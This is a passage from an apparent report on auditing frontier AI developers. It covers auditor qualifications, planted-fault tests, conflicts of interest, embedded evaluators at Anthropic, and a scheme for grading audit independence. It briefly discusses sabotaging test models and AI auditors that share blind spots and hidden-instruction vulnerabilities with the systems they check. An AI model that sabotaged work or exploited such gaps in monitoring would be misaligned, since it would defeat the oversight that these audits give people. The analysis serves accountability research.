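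Outside auditors choose their own targets and can publish without anyone's approval, so they may examine a system that a company would leave out of an audit it commissioned. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the EU needs audits by researchers and civil society for this reason, alongside official ones. But outsiders can seldom see logs, internal documents or the model's weights. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) lists struggles for access and vague performance standards among the problems that have weakened outside audits in other fields too. If a hospital let an academic run its model on 2,000 X-rays with known diagnoses, she could establish that it misses too many pneumonias in older patients, but she probably could not find out whether the vendor had known.

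### What an audit team has to know

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees broadly agreed that the job requires technical knowledge, fluency in the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs. Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors must also understand a system's wider effects on society and the sector in which people use it.

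For a frontier developer such as Larkfield, the list might be:

- Model testing. Somebody has to know whether a score of 47% reflects the model's ability or a badly written prompt.
- Security. Somebody has to understand how a thief could copy the weights, including routes that the company's list of accounts doesn't show.
- Governance. Somebody has to see whether the chief safety officer could really have stopped the launch or only signed a form.
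- Evidence and interviewing. Somebody has to notice that a log refers to the wrong version, and to ask an engineer an open question and then wait for the answer.

Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, sets a stricter requirement. He told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. If a role is missing from the audit team, he said, "then that role can't be audited."

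A good argument for his rule is that engineers can explain away almost any oddity to someone who has never done their job, and a team that lacks a specialist may not notice what it is missing. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) gives an example from another industry. The Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 workers. The inspection firm TÜV India had audited the facility against a code of conduct that did not cover the building's structure, so the audit did not call for a structural engineer.

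Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict. Checking work usually takes less skill than doing it, and some checks need no specialist at all. Anyone careful could have found that two of Larkfield's tests had the wrong version number. A large developer also has so many specialised roles that few audits could afford a team with one auditor for each. A weaker rule seems right: for every judgement on which the conclusion depends, somebody on the team must be able to tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Larkfield's auditor needed such a person to decide whether the toxin score could have risen by three points.

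### Consortia and subcontractors

If no single firm has all these people, several can work together. Brundage and colleagues recommend consortia, in which organisations share an audit, and subcontracting, in which a lead auditor hires others for parts of it. For example, an accounting firm could lead Larkfield's audit while METR tests the model and a security company checks who can copy the weights.

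The rules differ on how far auditors may rely on outside expertise. Illinois accepts experience of "employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety, so a firm can apparently hire experts for a particular audit. ISO's standard for certifiers of AI management systems bans outsourcing to other organisations but allows the use of individual external auditors and technical experts.

The main danger is that the team misses a serious problem because each member sees only part of it. Suppose the security company finds that a few former staff can still copy Larkfield's weights, and regards this as untidy but common. METR finds that the unfiltered model gives useful help with a toxin, but is reassured because it believes only current staff can use it. Each finding looks tolerable alone, but together they mean that former staff could copy a dangerous model. The lead auditor has to understand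 both subjects well enough to connect the findings, and has to sign a conclusion that rests partly on work she could not have done herself.

### What is known about working auditors

Algorithm auditing was an unsettled occupation before frontier auditing expanded. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits or was directly relevant to them. They also surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading figures. They recommended, among other things, formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation.

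Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people involved with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers distinguished four auditor roles that offered different services and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors.

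The law's lack of detail partly explains the disagreement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York's rules do not specify whether the auditor examines the hiring tool alone, the whole decision process around it or only part of that process. The rules also do not specify how auditors get access to the tool or how they interpret the evidence. Someone who can calculate the ratio between two selection rates may be competent to audit the tool alone but not the whole decision process.

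Software can already do the arithmetic in a bias audit, so an auditor's skill lies mostly in judging whether the results are meaningful. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the New York law and built a tool that runs the required tests. Both work for Eticas, which has an interest in selling such tools, but they also report problems that arithmetic won't solve, including unreliable data and groups that the law leaves out. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which sets out a method for auditing under the same law, warns that a purely mathematical view of bias cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes.

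### Many firms, few frontier specialists

The UK government estimated that more than 524 companies worked in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024 and that the sector employed about 12,500 people. The same document elsewhere estimates that there are 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the count evidently depends on who qualifies. Third-party providers make up a relatively small part of the market, and BSI says that AI developers themselves provide many of these services. Firms told the government that they struggled to find staff with the full range of skills, and they mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use.

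The shortage is worse for frontier models. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the skills needed, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". METR is one of the few organisations with relevant experience, and in October 2026 six of its staff were due to receive access similar to that of a developer's employees. Irwin's main example of rising demand is a Massachusetts bill that legislators were still negotiating in November. It would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months.

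For a rough idea of what kind of shortage this is, suppose that six developers each need one compliance audit and three risk evaluations a year, and that each job takes ten specialists six weeks. These staffing figures are guesses.

- jobs: 6 × 4 = 24 a year
- work: 24 × 10 × 6 = 1,440 person-weeks
- staff needed: 1,440 / 48 working weeks = 30 people

Thirty people would be hard to find, even though the number is small, because they need rare skills and most people with those skills work for the developers or recently did. The work would also come in bursts. Illinois's audit duty starts on the same day for every developer that already qualifies, and if all six started their audits that week, they would need 60 specialists at once. Audit teams that matched the developers role for role would have to be even larger.

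More training would help, but it takes years, and poor training can make things worse. Faveri and colleagues fear that organisations that train and certify auditors will compete by making their courses quicker and less demanding, and they want governments to set a minimum standard. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicts that traditional auditors, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital will shape the field. All of these can increase the number of auditors quickly, but customers will find it hard to tell whether quality has kept up.

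### Four kinds of recognition

A customer who can't judge an auditor directly has to rely on some form of recognition. The main forms differ in who is recognised and in what somebody has checked:

| Form | Who receives it | What somebody has checked |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A firm or a person | Often only that they supplied the required information |
| Personal credential | A person | Training, experience or an examination |
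| Accreditation | An organisation | Its staff, procedures and impartiality |
| Performance test | A person or a team | How many known faults they found |

"Registration" can be misleading because its meaning varies. A listing on California's register of AI auditors under AB 1405 is not an endorsement. In the UK's roadmap, professional registration means that an authority has assessed someone's skills and experience against a professional standard, as with dentists. California's other new law, SB 813, is closer to accreditation, because the state will have to assess any body it recognises.

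Illinois's law requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" but does not specify to whom, so in practice each developer will decide whether its own auditor is competent, at least until somebody challenges the choice. The law's only example of competence is experience of hiring the right experts, which a firm could have without ever having found a fault. Latham & Watkins advise developers to start looking for auditors early, and suggest that firms with experience in cybersecurity or SOC 2 audits might acquire the expertise they lack by 2028.

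### ISO/IEC 42006

The most detailed rules so far apply to certification bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) published them in July as ISO/IEC 42006, and accreditors can use them to decide which certification bodies to recognise. BSI, which helped write ISO/IEC 42006 and sells certification, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers.

Each auditor must have:

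- education or professional training equivalent to a university degree;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three complete audits of management systems, within the past five years and under the supervision of a more experienced auditor;
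- continuing professional development.

The people who review the audit report before the certifier decides, and those who handle appeals, must meet the same requirements. Every auditor on the team needs a basic understanding of AI, but they can divide knowledge of the particular technology among them. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. This is a moderate version of Chiodo's idea, in which the team as a whole has to cover the subject.

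The lead auditor must have taken an active part in at least three complete audits. These would normally be audits of AI management systems, but ISO accepts audits of information security instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. Without this exception, hardly anyone could have led an AI audit at first, but it means that a customer may get a lead auditor who is new to AI management systems.

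These minimums are reasonable for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but meeting them would not qualify anyone to test a frontier model. The training amounts to three working days, and a year spent helping a bank install a chatbot could meet the requirement for AI experience. ISO also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

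### The UK's plan for a profession

In September 2025 the UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of outside AI assurance. It could recognise individual professionals, certify particular processes such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms.

It chose to start with individuals. Process certification can be slow and expensive, and a quality mark for a method might suggest that experts agree on the method when they don't. Accreditors need standards to use, and there were still few. UKAS, the national accreditation body, was running a pilot for certifiers of AI management systems. Certificates for individuals already existed, but it was hard to tell how good they were, and no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any.

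The government suggested auditing as a starting point because it is more mature than other kinds of AI assurance. But people first need to agree on what auditors should know. Groves and colleagues recommend modular "tracks", so that an auditor of credit-scoring systems can show different expertise from an auditor of social media. Their interviewees generally supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make audits much more effective.

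The government followed up in June 2026 by launching a consortium led by BCS, the computing institute. Its members include BSI, UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The group has an initial term of one year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information auditors need from companies. Several members sell certificates, qualifications or accreditation and would gain from a profession that requires them, though they also know the most about running such a profession.

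techUK, the trade association that leads the group's industry advisers, reported in *One year on* (2026) that the group was still working on all three in September 2026. The UK had no agreed competency framework for AI assurance and no professional body to uphold standards. The credibility of an AI auditor's certificate in Britain therefore still depends mainly on the issuer's reputation.

For frontier auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose tiers of accreditation with endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This body would write standards for the government to approve and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The threat of revocation might be more useful than the initial check, because revocation could depend on the quality of the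 auditor's actual work.

### Testing with planted faults

Degrees and years of experience are only indirect evidence that an auditor finds faults. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that EU rules for audits under the Digital Services Act distinguish inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. In ordinary audit usage, inherent risk is the risk that a company's activities lead to a breach, control risk is the risk that its controls don't prevent or correct the breach, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it. Only detection risk depends on the auditor's competence, and it is measurable in principle.

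The most direct way to test an auditor's competence is to plant faults and count how many the auditor finds. If a team finds 7 of 10, the best estimate of its detection rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If it finds 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%. A handful of planted faults can therefore reveal a very bad auditor, but it is too few to tell which of two decent auditors is better.

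The test also needs items without faults, because an auditor who flags everything will find every fault. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are faulty, and an auditor catches 80% of the faulty items but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. She finds 40 faults and raises 95 false alarms, so only about 30% of her findings are real. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) want audit reports to state the auditor's false alarm rate and what the audit could detect, where these have been measured.

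Researchers have tested auditors on models with planted faults, but the results are weak evidence of how competent human auditors are. In the blind experiment by Marks and colleagues, the teams had different access to the model and only one flaw to find. In AuditBench, the auditor was an AI agent. In the trial with sabotaging models, the human auditor classified all five models correctly, but someone with a true accuracy of 55% would do so about one time in 20.

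An examiner could test the rest of an auditor's work in the same way, by inventing a company with a backdated approval, a log from the wrong version and an employee who reveals something only if asked. Every candidate could audit the same company, and no real developer would have to give them access. But auditors who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual, so the results would show their best work.

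### Repeat audits and agreement

A second team can audit the same system without knowing what the first one found. If the first finds 12 material faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, then the first team found 6 of the second team's 10, or 60%. If the teams work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the likely total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together, the two teams found 16 different faults, so an estimated four remain undetected. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

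The assumption of independence is doubtful, because auditors tend to find the same things difficult. Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this, which they apply to auditors that are themselves AI systems. If two auditors each have a chance *m* of missing a fault, and their misses have a correlation *r*, then

chance that both miss it = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If two auditors each miss 30% of faults, they will both miss 9% of faults if their errors are independent, and 19.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Adding more auditors with the same correlation helps little, since ten of them are equivalent to fewer than two independent auditors.

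Shared blind spots are a practical problem for audits that rely on AI tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families of models provided only about two independent votes. They also cite an older experiment that found the same weakness in people, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. If the two teams in the example shared a blind spot, more than four faults would remain. A second team with a different background is more likely to find them, but its list may overlap so little with the first team's that the formula overestimates the total.

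Agreement between auditors is easier to measure, since both can work from the same evidence. Suppose two auditors each check 100 commitments, and each decides that the company has met 90 of them. They reach the same verdict on 88, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 82. They have only four failures in common out of the ten that each reported. If the criteria are vague, disagreement doesn't prove that either auditor is incompetent. Two auditors with the same training can also agree on a wrong answer. A test of agreement is therefore most informative when the criteria are clear and somebody already knows the right answers.

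Neither Illinois's law nor ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to pass a test with planted faults or to have a second team repeat their work. The closest ISO requirement is that, where applicable, another competent auditor should have watched the auditor at work. An observer can see whether the auditor asks sensible questions, but will probably miss the same hidden faults the auditor misses.

Customers can test an auditor themselves, without waiting for a regulator to do it. A hospital, for example, could ask the vendor of its X-ray model for two copies, one of them deliberately made worse at finding pneumonia in older patients, and send both to the auditing firm without saying which is which. If the firm passes both, the hospital has good reason to distrust the firm's report.

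## Whether auditors are independent

An auditor has to be able to find faults and also be independent. Independence means that nobody with a stake in the result can influence what the auditor examines, concludes or publishes. A hospital can test whether an auditing firm is able to find a fault by sending it two copies of an X-ray model, one of them deliberately made worse. But this test doesn't show whether the firm would report the fault if the vendor paid for the audit and might not hire it again.

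### Money, jobs and access

In most AI audits, the auditee chooses the auditor and pays the fee. This can distort results even if everyone is honest. Suppose five firms could audit Larkfield, and each has a 20% chance of regarding the skipped toxin test as a minor matter. If Larkfield sounds out all five before signing a contract, the chance that at least one is lenient is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

Over time, lenient firms get more work and strict ones get less. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for lenient auditors.

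A firm can also depend too heavily on one client. The accountants' international code of ethics requires extra safeguards when one public-interest client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. A firm whose only work was auditing six frontier developers for equal fees would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above that threshold.

An auditor that also sells advice to the company it audits has more income to lose if it displeases that company, and may end up judging its own work. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal.

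A current example is the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture also helps other companies deploy AI, and in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. A damning evaluation of Claude could therefore reduce Accenture's sales. Faculty would not necessarily soften its findings, but a reader of a favourable report would want to know about the connection.

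Staff who move between auditors and developers raise similar doubts. An auditor who hopes to work at Larkfield has a reason not to embarrass it. A former Larkfield engineer who audits the company may have to criticise old friends, or may still own shares in it. Frontier auditors can hardly avoid hiring such people, because most people with the necessary skills have worked for a developer.

A developer that grants access voluntarily can end it, or restrict it less openly by answering questions slowly or offering a narrower scope next time. An evaluator who expects this may tone down a report without being asked.

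### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how much these pressures matter comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things at once:

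- The experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than most plants had been paying.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the auditor's measurements. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers also sent their own teams to measure pollution in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

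Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one. Their competence and character were the same in both, so the difference must have come from the incentives.

The plants then reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The pollution limits and penalties had not changed, so the plants were responding to auditors who were more likely to report truthfully.

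The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment is evidence that they work as a package, but it can't establish how much each one contributed. For example, it doesn't show whether central payment would work without the back-checks.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat, because a developer about to launch wants a clean report just as a factory owner there wanted a reading below the limit. No comparable figure exists for how often AI auditors report falsely. They may well do better than the Gujarat auditors, since some value their reputations more than any one fee.

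Back-checks might work better for some AI audits than they did for factories. A factory's emissions change from hour to hour, but Larkfield can save the exact version of its model, so a second team could run the toxin test on it months later and compare the scores. Judgements are harder to check. If the first auditor concluded that Larkfield's safeguards were "appropriate" and the second disagreed, the disagreement might only reflect how vague the word is.

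Two other differences make the Gujarat results harder to repeat for AI. Gujarat had many interchangeable auditors, but few firms can examine a frontier model, so random assignment might send a biological-weapons audit to a team without a biologist. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant, whereas Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, so a truthful report might have less effect in Illinois.

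There are too few frontier developers for a similar experiment on them to give clear results. Hiring software would be a better subject, because hundreds of employers in New York need a bias audit every year, and the city could assign auditors at random to half of them.

### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what its employees have. These "embedded" evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they are trained. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals.

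According to Krywko, the evaluators would have as much access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto publication. Embedding has no fixed end, so it is not an ad-hoc audit, but embedded evaluators can still publish reports about a particular date.

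The main argument for embedding is that a company otherwise decides what outsiders learn. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points out that Amodei concedes this in his essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement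 may have been true, but outsiders who had only that statement could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a more important matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

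### Badges, drinks and redactions

Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, called Amodei's proposal "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge, a desk and staff drinks on Fridays become almost friends with the people they have to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Cultural capture means auditors gradually adopt the company's outlook, until a risk that would have alarmed them on the first day seems normal.

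Amodei's own precedent somewhat supports this worry. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had not acted sooner. His 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to the banks. One interviewee recalled seeing supervisors captured within three weeks of starting the job. Those supervisors had legal authority and did not depend on the banks for their salaries.

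METR also had ties to developers before anyone had a desk at Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has since published its disagreement about the warning threshold, which is some evidence that it can criticise Anthropic. His point about authority still holds, because METR can't delay a launch even if it publishes an objection.

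Chiodo's position contains some tension, because he also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents. An auditor can't question engineers for months without getting to know some of them. A company could rotate evaluators every year or so, or have colleagues who never visit the office review their conclusions. With rotation, though, each newcomer takes time to learn where to look.

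The dispute about redaction is harder to settle. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right in its first proposal to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects the company to base its redactions on political and commercial reasons, whatever the technical justification.

The first large test came within weeks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the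 important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Every audit contract should include that right to describe what is missing. Without it, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. But they still can't check METR's reasoning. Both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence, so a third group of experts might have reached a different conclusion.

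Anthropic's justification is also difficult to judge from outside. Information that would help a rival develop AI faster is commercially valuable, and releasing it could make the race more dangerous, so redacting it serves both the company's profits and its stated safety aims. Someone who works for neither side, such as a court or regulator, could read the redacted passages and decide whether the reasons hold, but Illinois's officials will receive only redacted audit reports. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration publishes the results of drug inspections, as Manheim and colleagues note.

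### Employees who talk to auditors

Auditors also depend on employees who feel free to talk to them. Suppose Larkfield dismisses the engineer who mentioned the unfiltered model. The company accuses her of giving the auditor confidential details unrelated to the audit, and she replies that answering the auditor's questions was part of her job.

An employee can mishandle confidential material while talking to a legitimate evaluator, and an employer can use a confidentiality rule to punish someone for an unwelcome conversation. Outsiders may not be able to tell these cases apart.

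Either way, Larkfield's next auditor would have trouble getting information, because careful engineers will say little if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. A company can reduce this fear by giving staff and evaluators the same written list of what staff may share, and through which channels, before the audit starts. It could also agree to have an outsider review any disciplinary case that involves a conversation with an auditor. The company could still punish real leaks.

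### Bans and cooling-off periods

The simplest remedy is to prohibit the relationships that create a conflict. The Illinois General Assembly did this in SB 315, under which neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other. The developer may pay for the auditor's services, but not by an amount that depends on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", and its wording leaves several cases open:

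- An auditor's employee owns shares in the developer. The ban names the two organisations, and the Act requires the report to disclose conflicts among individual staff without requiring the auditor to remove anyone.
- The auditor's parent company owns the shares. The Act defines "affiliate", but does not use the word in the ban.
- The auditor earns more from advising the developer than from auditing it. A court might call the advisory contract a financial interest, or might treat it as permitted payment for "services", which the Act does not limit to the audit.
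- A nonprofit auditor relies on a donor whose wealth is in the developer's shares.

A reasonable court could close some of these gaps, but a developer could still legally replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The auditor's fee for this year's work would not depend on the result, but next year's contract would. Auditors in Gujarat were in essentially this position under the old system.

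Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions. California's AB 1405 requires a 12-month wait for staff who come from the auditee, but lets auditors take a job there as soon as the audit ends. American accounting law is stricter about auditors who join the auditee. If a company hires someone from its audit team as, for example, its chief financial officer within a year, the accounting firm may no longer audit it.

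In a field with so few specialists, a long waiting period before auditing a former employer could do harm by leaving qualified people idle. That harm is limited because someone who has just left OpenAI could still audit five other developers, although those developers might not want a rival's former engineer reading their secrets. Shares in a former employer are easier to deal with, because auditors can be required to sell them. A year's wait alone would leave that conflict of interest in place.

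### Who pays and who assigns

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but it is paying Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The arrangement is meant to be temporary, but it may last a while, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

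Donations could also pay for audits. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to models and computing credits. With donations, an auditor doesn't need fees from the companies it audits, but a donor can also have opinions about which developers deserve criticism, and donations may not cover yearly audits of the whole industry.

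In a pooled system, all developers would pay into a fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the auditors. The cost would be manageable. Suppose six developers each have an audit that costs $1 million, and the fund spends another 20% on back-checks:

6 × $1 million × 1.2 = $7.2 million a year

Each developer would pay $1.2 million. Even for a company with revenue of only $500 million, this is 0.24% of revenue.

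Assigning auditors at random from the whole profession could produce unsuitable teams. The body could instead list the firms that are qualified for a particular audit and have no conflicts of interest, then pick one at random. Even with only three firms on the list, a firm would gain nothing by being lenient, because the developer could not reward it with the next contract.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a similar arrangement for federal law, in which developers would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one. Much would depend on who did the rating, since strict evaluators would still lose work if developers' satisfaction affected the scores.

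If the government paid auditors, developers would have no influence over fees, but an administration could favour some companies or cut the budget after an awkward report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence, so a fund with a fixed levy seems safer than a yearly vote on spending.

A law could also make access harder to withdraw. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would cover auditing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic has promised access but can end the arrangement whenever it likes. It could no longer do so if such a law gave evaluators a right to enter and to publish.

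### Inspecting the auditors

Rules about fees and jobs reduce the temptation to write a dishonest report, but somebody also has to check the reports. Brundage and colleagues' model for an "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after Enron and other scandals. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors review selected audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints the board's members, and most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers.

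The board reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. An auditor can reach the right conclusion with too little evidence, so these figures don't show how many accounts were wrong. The board also tends to select riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these firms fell short despite having agreed standards and two decades of inspections, which AI auditors lack.

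The rate at the four largest firms was lower, and it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. It is hard to know how much of that improvement the inspections caused, but without them the public would not have learned about the problem.

The board has had its own conflicts of interest. KPMG, one of the firms it inspects, hired former board employees and obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors were about to examine. One leak came from a board employee who hoped for a job at the firm. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for its staff's cheating on training exams. An overseer of AI auditors would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the auditors and the developers, so it would need cooling-off rules at least as strict as theirs.

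Such a body also needs lasting political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the accounting board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision.

An AI board would have one advantage over the accountants' board. There will be so few frontier audits at first that it could inspect them all, so nobody could try to predict which ones it would choose. Even before such a board exists, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. Of these funders, insurers have the strongest reason to want honest assessments.

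### Grading independence

The labels "independent" and "not independent" hide most of these differences. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on three dimensions. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, including those in which another AI agent does some of the work.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What an AI auditor shares with the system | Who could have altered the evidence |
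|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards and tools | The system itself, since the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Some tools or safeguards, but not the same model version | The company or its technology provider, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | At most a cloud provider | Only someone who falsified a record before signing it into a tamper-evident log |
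| 3 | A body such as a regulator appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component, and a separate route to the data | Only someone who broke the protected hardware that produced the record |

The second dimension is new to auditing. Suppose Larkfield's auditor uses an AI agent to read thousands of test logs, and the agent runs on Larkfield's own model. If that model fails to recognise a kind of dangerous answer, the agent probably will too. A hidden instruction that worked on the model may also work on the agent. The audit gets a 0 on this dimension, even though the firm has no other connection to Larkfield. If the firm does not disclose which model it uses, the audit can get at most a 1. A human who repeats a check without AI shares no components with the model.

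An audit's overall grade is its lowest score, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. A regulator-appointed auditor who used the auditee's own model and relied on its account of events would therefore get a 0 overall. Ghanem and Al-Bander tentatively suggest at least a 2 on every dimension for high-risk systems. For safety-critical ones, they want a 3 for control and evidence. They also require that a named human with the authority to withhold the opinion sign it.

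To illustrate the effect of a shared model, they calculate how many of the faults that an AI agent missed in its own work an audit would find and report. They assume that 90% of the misses of an auditor from the same model family have the same cause as the agent's. Such an auditor would catch only about 10% of the faults that got past the agent. If an internal team then reports 60% of what it catches, the result is

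0.099 × 0.6 = 5.9%

An outside firm that used the same model family would do little better, at 8.9% for most types of fault. With a different vendor's model, fixed rules for the main checks, and protected records, the figure would be at least 77%. These percentages all follow from assumptions stated in the paper, not from measurements of real audits.

The model's assumption that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds looks optimistic, since the pollution auditors in Gujarat reported at most 12% of violations. If an AI auditor were equally reluctant to report faults, the 77% would fall to about 10%, so who pays could matter as much as which model the auditor uses.

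The overall grade can also mislead. A 2 for control may not be as good as a 2 for evidence, and an auditor who improves two dimensions gets no credit if the third stays low. Publishing all three scores, as the protocol requires, partly solves this. Larkfield's auditor would get a 2 for control, because Larkfield paid the fee, and a 1 for evidence, because the test logs came from Larkfield's own systems. An easy improvement for the next audit would be to have an outsider keep a tamper-evident copy of the logs.

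Social ties don't affect the score. An evaluator whom a regulator appoints and pays would get a 3 for control even after socializing with the staff every week for five years.

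## What audits have found and changed

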